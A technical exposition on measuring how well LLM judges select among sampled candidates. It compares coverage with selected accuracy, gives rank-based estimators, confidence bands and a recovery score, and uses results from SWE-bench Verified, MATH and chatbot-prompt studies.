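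A pool from one generator is the better default for testing a judge. A mixed pool is appropriate if the system in use will mix models, but the evaluator has to copy the mixture exactly. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that a pool with four answers from each of two models is not equivalent to eight draws from a single source. A random pair from such a pool contains one answer from each model 57% of the time, compared with 50% if a system chose the model for each answer by coin flip.

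Mixing models may also raise coverage by less than expected. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, and their per-problem success rates have a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar calculated that mixing them would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### Ties, unusable answers and rejection

Several small rules can move selected accuracy, so the evaluator should fix them before looking at the results.

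Judges that give whole-number scores produce many ties. If a program sorts candidates by score and takes the first, it breaks each tie by position in the file. Shah and Li warn about this for the usual stable sort, which keeps tied items in their original order. This does the most harm when the file lists correct answers first, because the judge then gets credit for every tie that includes one. Choosing at random among the tied candidates avoids the problem, and the formula below gives the average result. Taking the earliest tied candidate is also harmless on average if the file is in generation order, because position doesn't affect the quality of independent draws.

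Some candidates contain no answer. In the MMLU-Pro study, 5.2% of responses had no valid letter at the end. Sarkar and Baichoo had decided beforehand to count these as wrong and give them the lowest score.

A prompted judge may also give the same candidate different scores on different calls. The evaluator is then also testing how many calls the judge averages per candidate, and more calls don't always help. Shah and Li give an example with two candidates whose true scores are 0 and 0.5, where each call adds an error of either +1 or −1 with equal chance. The judge picks the better candidate 75% of the time with one call per candidate, but 69% of the time when it averages two.

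Using such a judge's scores to measure the winner's quality creates a second problem. The highest of many noisy scores usually contains an error in the candidate's favor, so the winning score rises as the pool grows, even if all candidates are equally good. Shah and Li's remedy is to choose the winner with some of the scores and evaluate it with others. The problem does not arise with an answer key, provided that the key alone decides whether the winner is correct.

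#### When the judge rejects everything

A judge that accepts or rejects each candidate may reject all of them. The evaluator must decide whether the system then submits nothing, which counts as a failure, or submits one of the rejected candidates.

In Iyengar's SWE-bench Verified experiment, a threshold for accepting fixes rejected about 23% of the correct ones, which lowered the share of bugs fixed with a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. On a plot, the two curves would be 7.4 points apart at k = 1, even though there is only one fix to choose from. The gap would be zero if the system submitted that fix even when the judge rejected it.

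Picking the highest-scoring fix always returns an answer. In the same experiment, it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 1.8 points with one attempt and by 4.4 points with sixteen. With one attempt there is only one fix to pick, so the entire 1.8-point difference comes from cases where the threshold rejected it.

A test of selection should by default require the judge to choose a candidate, so that both curves start from the same value. If the system passes rejected cases to a person, the evaluator should instead allow rejection and report the shares of problems with a correct submission, a wrong submission and no submission. In such a system, a rejection may do much less harm than a wrong submission, and it is the right verdict when no candidate is correct, but selected accuracy doesn't count it as a success.

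### Estimating the curves

#### Coverage

Take a problem with c correct candidates among N. Chen and colleagues estimate the chance that k candidates include a correct one by

$$\text{coverage}(k)=1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all size-k subsets that contain no correct candidate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling would equal the true chance.

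Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate c/N into the formula 1 − (1−p)<sup>k</sup> gives a biased estimate of coverage, one that is too low on average. Suppose the true success rate is 5% and the evaluator draws ten samples to estimate coverage at k = 10. True coverage is then 40%. About 60% of such pools contain no correct answer and give an estimate of zero. Those with one correct answer give 65%, and the average over all pools is only 28%. In a test of a judge, this error makes the gap look smaller than it is.

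#### Selected accuracy

The matching estimate for a judge that picks the highest score uses the candidates' ranks. Let r = 1 be the highest-scoring candidate and r = N the lowest, with no ties for now. The candidate at rank r wins a subset if it is in the subset and the other k − 1 members all come from the N − r candidates below it. Adding up these chances for the correct candidates gives

$$\text{selected accuracy}(k)=\sum_{r\ \text{correct}}\frac{\binom{N-r}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

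*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this method to avoid wastefully sampling new answers for each pool size, and credits it to a 2021 paper by Nakano and colleagues. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies the same weights to 256 samples per prompt. Brown and colleagues approximate the same quantity by averaging over 100 random subsets, while the formula gives the exact average over all subsets.

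Suppose there are ten candidates for a problem, and the two correct ones rank 3rd and 7th by the judge's score.

| k | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.222 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.778 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At k = 2, for example, there are 45 pairs. The judge picks the correct candidate at rank 3 in the seven pairs where the other candidate ranks lower, and the correct candidate at rank 7 in three, so selected accuracy is 10/45 = 0.222. As k grows, subsets are more likely to include one of the two wrong answers at the top. From k = 9 every subset includes at least one of them, and selected accuracy is zero. Choosing at random would give 0.2 at every k, so on this problem the judge is worse than chance from k = 4.

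The evaluator computes both curves for every problem and averages them over the benchmark. A single problem's curve is weak evidence about the judge, since another ten samples might have put a correct answer first.

#### Computing the weights

The binomial coefficients get very large. With N = 10,000 and k = 5,000, the denominator has about 3,000 digits. Chen and colleagues therefore published a short script that computes coverage as a product. If fewer than k candidates are wrong, coverage is 1, and otherwise

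$$\text{coverage}(k)=1-\prod_{i=N-c+1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right).$$

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar product for the rank weights. Equivalently, the top candidate has weight k/N, and multiplying the weight at rank r by (N−r−k+1)/(N−r) gives the weight at rank r + 1.

For tied scores, Sarkar and Baichoo treat each group of tied candidates as a unit. If a group has d members and m candidates score strictly below it, the group adds

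$$\left(\text{share of the group that is correct}\right)\times\frac{\binom{m+d}{k}-\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

to selected accuracy. The fraction is the chance that the winner comes from this group. If the top three candidates in the example had the same score, selected accuracy at k = 10 would be 1/3. A program that broke the tie by file order would give either 0 or 1.

The formula also covers a judge that only accepts or rejects, since that is a judge with two scores. Adding both groups gives the curve for a system that submits a random candidate when the judge rejects them all, and leaving out the rejected group gives the curve for a system that submits nothing in that case.

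#### Judges without a fixed ranking

*Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that rescaling a judge's scores in any way that keeps their order leaves the whole curve unchanged. A judge whose scores nearly all fall between 0.90 and 0.95 is therefore at no disadvantage.

But the ranking must not depend on which other candidates are in the subset. If a judge compares candidates with each other, its pick from a hundred may differ from its pick from five. The evaluator then has to run the judge on subsets at each k, which takes more computation. The winner of a majority vote also depends on the whole subset. Sarkar and Baichoo estimate the majority-vote curve by averaging over random subsets, which needs no further judging because the final answers are already in the table.

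### How uncertain the curves are

On each problem, let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the chosen candidate is correct at a given k, and let θ be its average over M problems. For a problem picked at random, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\theta(1-\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i(1-p_i)+\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

The variance in whether the chosen answer is right has two parts. The first comes from chance within a problem, because a new set of samples might have led to a different choice. The second comes from differences between problems. If the chosen answer is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is within problems and 0.16 is between them.

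In the 185 judge and answer sets, about three quarters of the variance at k = 64 came from differences between problems. These differences cause no error in a claim about only the listed problems, as long as every problem gets the same number of samples. But if the claim is about problems of this kind in general, the choice of problems is usually the main source of error, and drawing more samples for the same problems does little to reduce it.

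For the general claim, Shah and Li recommend treating each problem with its pool as one observation, however many candidates the pool contains. The evaluator computes the gap for each problem, takes the standard deviation of the gaps, and divides by the square root of the number of problems. In the 2024 MATH experiment, the gap was 57 points on 128 problems, with 10,000 samples for each. Treating each problem as either missed or not gives a 95% interval from about 48 to 66 points.

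The shaded bands around Brown and colleagues' selection curves show one standard deviation across random subsets of the same pool. At k = 10,000, the only possible subset is the whole pool, so a band computed this way has zero width, even though the uncertainty from having only 128 problems remains.

#### Choosing k from the curve

People often use the whole selected-accuracy curve to decide how many candidates to sample, choosing the k where it peaks or levels off. An ordinary 95% interval at that k is misleading because the point may stand out partly through luck, and a curve with 64 points has 64 chances for one of them to look better than it is.

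Sarkar and Baichoo recommend a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% probability. The interval at any k is then safe to use, however the reader chose that k. The band also shows which values of k could be best. If the band's upper edge at one k is below its lower edge at another, the first k is not the best.

The bootstrap is a common way to make such a band. It involves resampling the answers to each question many times and seeing how much the curve moves. Sarkar and Baichoo tested a bootstrap band with a nominal level of 95% on data where they could compute the true curve exactly. The band missed some part of the curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, which is about twelve runs more than the acceptable 5%. That excess is too small to show that bootstrap bands are useless. The stronger objection is that they come with no guarantee, so a user with a different benchmark can't tell whether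 the excess will be small there too.

#### What a guaranteed band costs

For the 100 MMLU-Pro questions, one run of 64 answers per question (6,400 in all) gives an unbiased estimate of every point from k = 1 to 64. A standard design with a fixed number of samples needs 192,000 answers to produce a band that guarantees all of these points to within 1/32, or about three percentage points.

Sarkar and Baichoo reduced this to 79,133 with a method that works in pairs of rounds. The generator answers every question afresh in each round, and the number of questions on which the two rounds' outcomes differ directly measures the variance within questions. The band can therefore exclude the variance between questions, which is irrelevant to a claim about a fixed list. Once the band is narrow enough at the largest values of k, later rounds draw fewer answers. Generating the answers cost $1.91, compared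 with $4.61 for the fixed design.

How many answers the method saves depends on the precision required. When Sarkar and Baichoo asked only for a band of about six points either side, their method needed more answers than the alternative that needed the fewest on all 185 test sets, because its first two rounds alone used more answers than the fixed design required.

The study also gives a lower bound on the gap between coverage and selection accuracy. Coverage rose from 73.6% with one answer to 96.0% with 64, while picking the answer with the highest mean log-probability raised accuracy only to 76.7%, a gap of about 19 points. At k = 64, the bottom of the coverage band was at least 12.5 points above the top of the selection band. Each band holds with 95% probability, so both hold together with at least 90% probability. At that confidence level, the gap on these 100 questions is at least 12.5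 points.

Guaranteeing the same precision for all questions of this type would be much harder. Sarkar and Baichoo's formula for the extra width is cautious because it assumes nothing about how the questions vary. With 64 values of k, it adds about 20 points on each side for 100 questions and about six for 1,000. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore use the budget to add questions before drawing more candidates for each one.

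#### How many correctness labels a curve needs

On some tasks, marking a candidate takes an expert's time or a long program run, but the selected-accuracy curve can be drawn with few marks. If the judge scores candidates in the order the generator produced them, its choice changes only when a new candidate beats every earlier score, so only those candidates need a mark.

If there are no ties, the candidate in position j sets a record with probability 1/j, because each of the first j candidates is equally likely to have the highest score. The expected number of marks for K candidates is therefore

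$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K,$$

which is about 4.7 for 64 candidates and 9.8 for 10,000. Ties can only lower it. In the MMLU-Pro study, the 79,133 answers needed 6,160 marks. Many were repeats of the same letter for the same question, so 256 different question-and-answer pairs covered them all.

Measuring coverage also requires grading candidates. The evaluator has to check each problem's candidates until it finds a correct one, which is quick on easy problems but means checking the whole pool on problems the generator never solves.

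Marking only the records has two further drawbacks. The evaluator can't use the rank formula to average over all subsets, because it needs a mark for every candidate, and so gets only one noisy outcome per sequence. The records also depend on the judge's scores, so a new judge will usually produce different ones. When marking takes little work, it is better to mark the whole pool once.

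## Turning the gap into a score for the judge

The gap alone is a poor score for a judge because its size depends on how much a perfect judge could have gained. On GSM8K, for example, majority vote had a gap of 13 points with the smaller Llama generator and 3 points with the larger one.

Ranking results by the gap can also put them in the wrong order. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, had a language model pick one of five answers written by a model of the same family. The tasks were programming problems from LiveCodeBench and science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

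| | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 72.3% | 47.6% |
| Judge's choice | 75.8% | 46.0% |
| Coverage | 84.1% | 50.7% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |

The gap is smaller on GPQA-Diamond, but the judge's selections scored lower there than submitting the first answer would have. There was also little to gain from selection, because all five answers were the same in 88% of the pools.

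### Recovery

Recovery places selected accuracy on a scale from a baseline to coverage:

$$\text{recovery}(k)=\frac{\text{selected accuracy}(k)-\text{baseline}}{\text{coverage}(k)-\text{baseline}}.$$

The score is the share of the available gain over a baseline that the judge recovers, so an oracle selector scores 100% and a judge that only matches the baseline scores zero. With the first answer as the baseline, Hu's judge scored 30% on LiveCodeBench and −56% on GPQA-Diamond, where its choices were less accurate than the first answer.

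One minus recovery is the gap divided by the largest gain over the baseline that any judge could have made. Judges with the same pool and baseline have the same denominator, so recovery ranks them in the same order as selected accuracy. Recovery is therefore useful mainly for comparing results from different pools.

If the baseline is a random choice from the pool, recovery also doesn't change when an evaluator drops the problems whose candidates are all right or all wrong. The judge, the random choice and the oracle selector score the same on those problems, so dropping them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The gap does change, as in the earlier example where such a filter raised it from 10 points to 24.

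Recovery is unstable when coverage is only slightly above the baseline, and undefined when the two are equal. Hu's GPQA-Diamond figure comes from three sampling runs over 198 questions. The first answer was wrong and another one was right in only 18 of the 594 resulting pools, so one more success or failure would move recovery by almost 6 points. An interval for recovery should come from resampling whole problems and recomputing selected accuracy, coverage and the baseline each time.

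### A worked case: SWE-bench Verified

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight independent attempts at each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Hidden tests determined which fixes were correct, and the judge never saw the test results. The judge voted five times on whether each fix worked, and the system dropped any fix that got no yes votes. GPT-5.4 nano then compared the remaining fixes in pairs, and the system submitted the one that won the most comparisons.

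A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs, coverage with eight attempts was 79.0%, and selected accuracy was 76.4%. Recovery was therefore

$$\frac{76.4-67.0}{79.0-67.0}=78.3\%.$$

In numbers of bugs, a perfect choice would have fixed 60 more than the single attempt, and the judge's choices fixed 47 more.

The system still failed on 118 bugs. For 105 of them (89%), the pool contained no correct fix. For the other 13 (11%), it contained a correct fix but the judge chose a wrong one. A perfect judge could therefore have raised the score by only 2.6 points. Doubling the attempts to sixteen covered only one more bug, raising coverage to 79.2%. Fixing most of the remaining bugs would require a generator that can fix bugs this one can't.

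The 78.3% is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the best result from several variants of the procedure that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried on the same pool. The lowest recovery was 63.3%. One bug changes recovery by 1.7 points, so small differences between the variants mean little.

### Choosing the baseline

The 67.0% baseline comes from a separate run with one attempt per bug. The eight attempts in the pool were right 68.4% of the time on average, and recovery measured from that average is 75.5%. The paper uses both baselines, so it lists a selected accuracy of 75.8% as a recovery of 73.3% in one table and 69.8% in another.

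Random choice from the pool is the best default baseline. Its expected accuracy is the average over all the candidates, which is also where the coverage and selection curves start at k = 1. If the candidates are interchangeable, the first candidate gives the same baseline on average, but with more noise. On another SWE-bench pool, from Gemma-4-31B, the first attempts fixed 61.8% of the bugs, while the average over all eight attempts was 56.0%. The judge's choices fixed 61.0%, and coverage was 74.8%. Recovery is therefore 27% when measured from random choice and −6% when measured from the first attempt. A difference of almost 6 points over 500 bugs is unlikely to be chance, so the first attempts may have differed from the others.

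Zhou and colleagues used a scale where 1 is a perfect choice and 0 is the greedy answer, which a generator produces when it always takes the most likely next token. A random choice scored −0.19 because the greedy answers were better than typical random samples. One small judge, Prometheus-2 7B, scored −0.11, which is better than chance but worse than skipping the judge and taking the greedy answer.

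Majority vote is a harder baseline to beat and often the most relevant one, since it needs no judge. The table uses results from Saad-Falcon and colleagues for 100 answers to each MATH-500 problem. Coverage was 98.6%, and the first answer was right 78.0% of the time.

| Selector | Selected accuracy | Recovery from first answer | Recovery from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten reward models | 75.4% | −13% | −49% |
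| Best reward model on a public leaderboard | 78.2% | 1% | −31% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 24% | 0% |
| Weighted combination of many judges | 93.4% | 75% | 67% |

The leaderboard's best reward model seems to make little difference when compared with taking the first answer, but replacing majority vote with it would lower accuracy by almost 5 points. Such results are common on maths problems. Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges on GSM8K and MATH, and none reliably beat majority vote.

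Random choice is also a flawed baseline, because bad candidates lower it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured recovery with graded quality scores instead of right and wrong, on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 as the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement over random choice. Adding a deliberately bad fifth answer to each pool raised recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. A high recovery may therefore mean only that the judge avoids obviously bad answers.

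### Accuracy when a correct candidate exists

A simpler score is the share of problems the judge gets right among those with at least one correct candidate. This equals selected accuracy divided by coverage, because the judge can't be right on any other problem. On SWE-bench Verified, it is 76.4/79.0, or 97%.

A random choice from the same pools would score 87%, because many pools contained mostly correct fixes. The judge's high score therefore means little without the random-choice figure beside it.

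Leaving out pools with only correct answers makes the test harder. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports selection accuracy only on pools of 32 that contain both right and wrong answers, with separate results for pools in which right answers are the minority. On those pools, its judge chose correctly 93% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, but only 38% of the time on GSM8K.

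The split can go further. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) writes the chance of success on a problem as an average over the possible numbers of correct candidates. If A(m) is the judge's accuracy when m of the k candidates are correct, then

$$\text{selected accuracy}(k)=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Pr(m\text{ correct})\,A(m).$$

A judge that chooses at random has A(m) = m/k. With eight candidates, a judge that is right half the time is four times as accurate as chance when one candidate is correct, but no better than chance when four are correct. Plotting A(m) against m/k shows where the judge helps, though there may be few problems at each value of m.

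### MATH and miniF2F-hard

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran similar tests on the harder MATH problems (levels 4 and 5) and on miniF2F-hard, a set of theorems to prove in Lean. For the theorems, the judge had to choose a proof without seeing whether Lean accepted it.

| | SWE-bench Verified | MATH | miniF2F-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 | 164 |
| Candidates per problem | 8 | 8 | 5 |
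| Single attempt | 67.0% | 48.8% | 19.5% |
| Selected accuracy | 76.4% | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| Coverage | 79.0% | 75.0% | 32.3% |
| Gap | 2.6 points | 3.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Recovery | 78% | 85% | 43% |
| Failures with no correct candidate | 89% | 87% | 90% |

The gap is wider on MATH than on SWE-bench Verified, but recovery is higher because there was more than twice as much to gain on MATH. A small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, selected the MATH answers, and it also did much better than majority vote, which scored 58.6%. Its recovery is 77% with majority vote as the baseline.

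On miniF2F-hard, the judge obtained less than half of the possible gain. It solved about nine more theorems than a single attempt would have, but the evidence that it helped at all is fairly weak (p = 0.064).

The last row of the table is almost the same for all three tasks, although recovery ranges from 43% to 85%. The split of failures shows whether the generator or the judge causes most of the remaining errors, but it can't serve as a score for the judge. On miniF2F-hard, the generator failed so often that even a weak judge accounts for only a tenth of the failures.

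### Recovery as the pool grows

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also compared selectors at different pool sizes on GSM-Plus, a set of modified GSM8K problems. They drew the smaller pools from the same eight answers per problem, so the generator and judge stayed the same. The recoveries below use the 49.1% accuracy of a single answer as the baseline.

| k | Coverage | Gap, pairwise judging | Recovery, pairwise judging | Recovery, scoring one at a time | Recovery, majority vote |
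|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 3.4 points | 77% | 54% | 3% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 5.3 points | 80% | 47% | 41% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 8.1 points | 77% | 40% | 52% |

With pairwise judging, the gap more than doubled, but recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge turns into correct choices, stayed nearly constant. The wider gap therefore isn't evidence that the judge got worse. The 95% interval for recovery at k = 8 is 73% to 81%.

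When the judge scored answers one at a time, recovery fell as the number of candidates grew, even though selected accuracy rose from 57.0% to 62.8%. One likely reason is that ties for the top score became more common, rising from 56% of pools at k = 2 to 93% at k = 8.

Recovery can also fall without ties, as a judge with constant error rates nears its precision ceiling. On the hard problem described earlier, recovery for the judge with a 10% false acceptance rate falls from 57% with ten candidates to 29% with a hundred.

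Majority vote had the opposite pattern. It recovered almost none of the gap at k = 2, where two different answers always tie, but it had overtaken one-at-a-time scoring by k = 8. A judge that beats majority vote in a small pool may therefore lose to it in a larger one.

The meaning of a negative recovery depends on the baseline. A judge that scores below random choice favors wrong answers over right ones on balance, but one that scores below majority vote or a greedy answer may still have some skill. On CommonGen, which asks for text that uses a given set of concepts, pairwise judging with a preliminary filter lowered accuracy from 80.5% for the first answer to 73.0%. The marking rule required every concept to appear, and the judge's comparisons did not match that rule well.

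Recovery measured from the first answer is also a net figure. On LiveCodeBench, Hu's judge replaced a wrong first answer with a right one in 199 cases and a right one with a wrong one in 98, for a recovery of 30%. Selecting with model-written tests fixed 80 wrong answers and replaced only 2 right ones with wrong ones, for a recovery of 23%. A user who needs to keep correct answers would probably prefer the tests, despite their lower recovery. On GPQA-Diamond, the judge fixed 5 wrong answers and replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones, so its recovery was negative.

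### Testing recovery on judges of known quality

If recovery measures how good a judge is, it should fall when someone makes the judge worse. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this with answers from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Hou took a perfect grader with access to the answer key and reversed its verdict on a random share of the answers. Another version of the grader checked only whether the answer was in the required format.

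A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and coverage was 77.2%.

| Selector | Selected accuracy | Recovery from random choice | Recovery from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 24% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% | 0% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% | −53% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% | −76% |
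| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% | −77% |

Recovery ranks the damaged graders in the right order and is about zero for the two that carry almost no information about correctness. But it falls much faster than the grader's accuracy on individual answers. A grader that is right 90% of the time loses 43% of the possible gain, and one that is right 70% of the time does far worse than majority vote, which ignores the grader and picks the most common answer.

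Hou attributes the steep loss to selection keeping only the top-scored answer, so errors never average out. Iyengar's accept-or-reject formula explains the loss more directly for a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. On a question where one answer in five is right, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time if 10% of verdicts are reversed, and 37% of the time if 30% are.

The reversals in this experiment are random, but a real judge's mistakes tend to cluster on wrong answers that look convincing. So the percentages don't measure how much a real judge with a 10% error rate would recover.

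Some evidence from real judges is consistent with this. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred a right answer to a wrong one, counting a tie as half. The rates were 90% on MATH, 88% on GSM-Plus and 68% on LiveCodeBench, and recovery fell in the same order, at 85%, 77% and 46%. This is only weak support, since there are just three pairs of figures and the tasks and generators also differed.

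Recovery still depends on the pool of candidates. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues applied the same pairwise selector to SWE-bench attempts from four generators, recovery ranged from 27% to 69%, although coverage was between 75% and 79% for all four. The wrong fixes from some generators may be harder to recognise. An evaluator comparing two judges therefore needs to run both on the same candidates, because a judge with 69% recovery on one pool is not necessarily better than a judge with 46% on another.

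### What to report

Landesberg and Sunkaraneni and colleagues each recommend a short list of numbers, and both lists include recovery. For the test described here, a report should give at least:

- the generator, the number of problems and the number of candidates per problem;
- the accuracy of a random choice, selected accuracy and coverage, all from the same pool and at several values of k;
- the accuracy of majority vote, wherever a program can compare final answers;
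- the number of problems with no correct candidate, and the number where the judge passed over a correct one;
- recovery, with its baseline and an interval from resampling problems.

The accuracies matter more than the recovery figure, because a reader can use them to work out recovery from any baseline.

It also helps to state how much computation the judging took. In the experiments by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, judging used 2.8% of the tokens on SWE-bench Verified but 98% on MATH. On MATH, a fair comparison would also include majority vote's accuracy when the generator spends those tokens on more answers.

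## Why agreement with reference labels does not predict selection

Before using a judge for selection, people usually compare its scores with reference labels over a large set of answers. A judge can do very well on this check and still turn none of the coverage gained from repeated sampling into higher selected accuracy.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an example in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. A model gets each easy question right 95% of the time and each hard question right 5% of the time. The judge scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard question 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time and answers scored 0.05 are right 5% of the time. If half the questions are easy, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.9.

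But all the answers to each question have the same score, so the judge's choice among them is random. Its selected accuracy stays at 50% however many candidates there are. With ten candidates per question, coverage is 70%, so the gap is 20 points and recovery is zero.

### Between problems and within a problem

A correlation between judge scores and reference labels over all answers combines two kinds of agreement. Between-problem agreement means the judge gives higher average scores to problems whose answers are better on average. Within-problem agreement means the judge scores the better answers to a problem above the worse ones. Selection only compares answers to the same problem, so only within-problem agreement helps.

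If every problem has the same number of candidates, the overall correlation splits exactly into two parts:

$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_O}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}.$$

Here B<sub>S</sub> is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between problems, and B<sub>O</sub> is the same share for the reference labels. When both shares are large, the second term is small even for a judge that ranks the answers to each problem well.

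Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They drew 30 answers per question from nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions, and used four methods to measure each model's confidence in its own answers. They then weighted a majority vote by that confidence. The last column shows how much smaller a weighted vote of ten answers was than a plain vote with the same accuracy.

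| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Right answer above wrong one, same question | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of stating 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated measure saved the fewest answers. The within-question measure put all four in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is fairly good evidence that calibration is the wrong check, although weighting a vote relies less on the scores than picking the single highest one does.

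### GPT-5 on 5,000 chatbot prompts

Landesberg measured both kinds of agreement on the 5,000 prompts mentioned earlier, where GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one of them under different instructions) and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the dataset included a reference quality score for each.

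The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The 95% interval for recovery was 18.9% to 23.3%. GPT-5 picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula above, between-prompt agreement therefore contributes 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and ranking within prompts contributes only 0.06. A judge with the same between-prompt agreement would have an overall correlation of 0.41 if it had no ability to rank answers to the same prompt, and 0.63 if its within-prompt correlation were perfect.

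Two further results show that the overall correlation can rise without any improvement in selection. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely while keeping their order. The overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery changed by only −0.3 points. Adding the deliberately bad fifth answer described earlier raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. GPT-5 ranked the bad answer correctly in 98.2% of the pairs where its scores differed, compared with 67.6% for pairs of ordinary answers. Bad candidates also inflate within-problem measures, so the test pool has to resemble the pool used in practice.

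The share of label variance that lies between problems differs by task. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 MATH problems from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, with 32 answers per problem, each labeled right or wrong. Only 30% of the label variance was between problems, and the overall correlation of 0.38 was much closer to the within-problem correlation of 0.30. Recovery was 30%, higher than on the chatbot prompts even though the overall correlation was lower.

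A pilot used four fresh answers per prompt from a single generator, as a typical system would. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts and another language model supplied the reference scores.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
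|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The five judges rank in the same order by overall correlation as by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. Overall correlation therefore has some use for comparing judges on the same answers, at least when the judges differ a lot, but it poorly predicts how much any one of them will recover.

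Between-problem agreement does matter when choosing across prompts, as when a developer keeps the best 30% of its collected answers as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that the reward model with the highest within-prompt accuracy selected a lower-rated set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating. A judge that is good for choosing among answers to one prompt may therefore be the wrong choice for selecting across prompts, and vice versa.

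### Ties and pairwise judging

In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When GPT-5 scored one answer higher, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time, but agreement falls to 55.2% if each tie counts as half right.

The judge can distinguish some of these tied answers when it compares them directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs, then compared the results with GPT-5's separate scores for the same answers.

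| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference, ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

With two candidates, a random choice is right half the time, so 80.6% agreement is 61.2% of the way from chance to perfect. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not. Direct comparison almost always produced a winner in these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Both recoveries are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

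The evidence for pools of four is mixed. Using whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 prompts, Landesberg found a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons. In two smaller tests that did run all six, direct comparison did worse:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scored separately | Recovery, all pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
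| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small. GPT-5 reached 79.8% with separate scores here but 21.0% in the main test, so the two tests probably differ in something besides size. These results are a reason to check pairwise judging at the intended pool size, but only weak evidence that it is generally worse.

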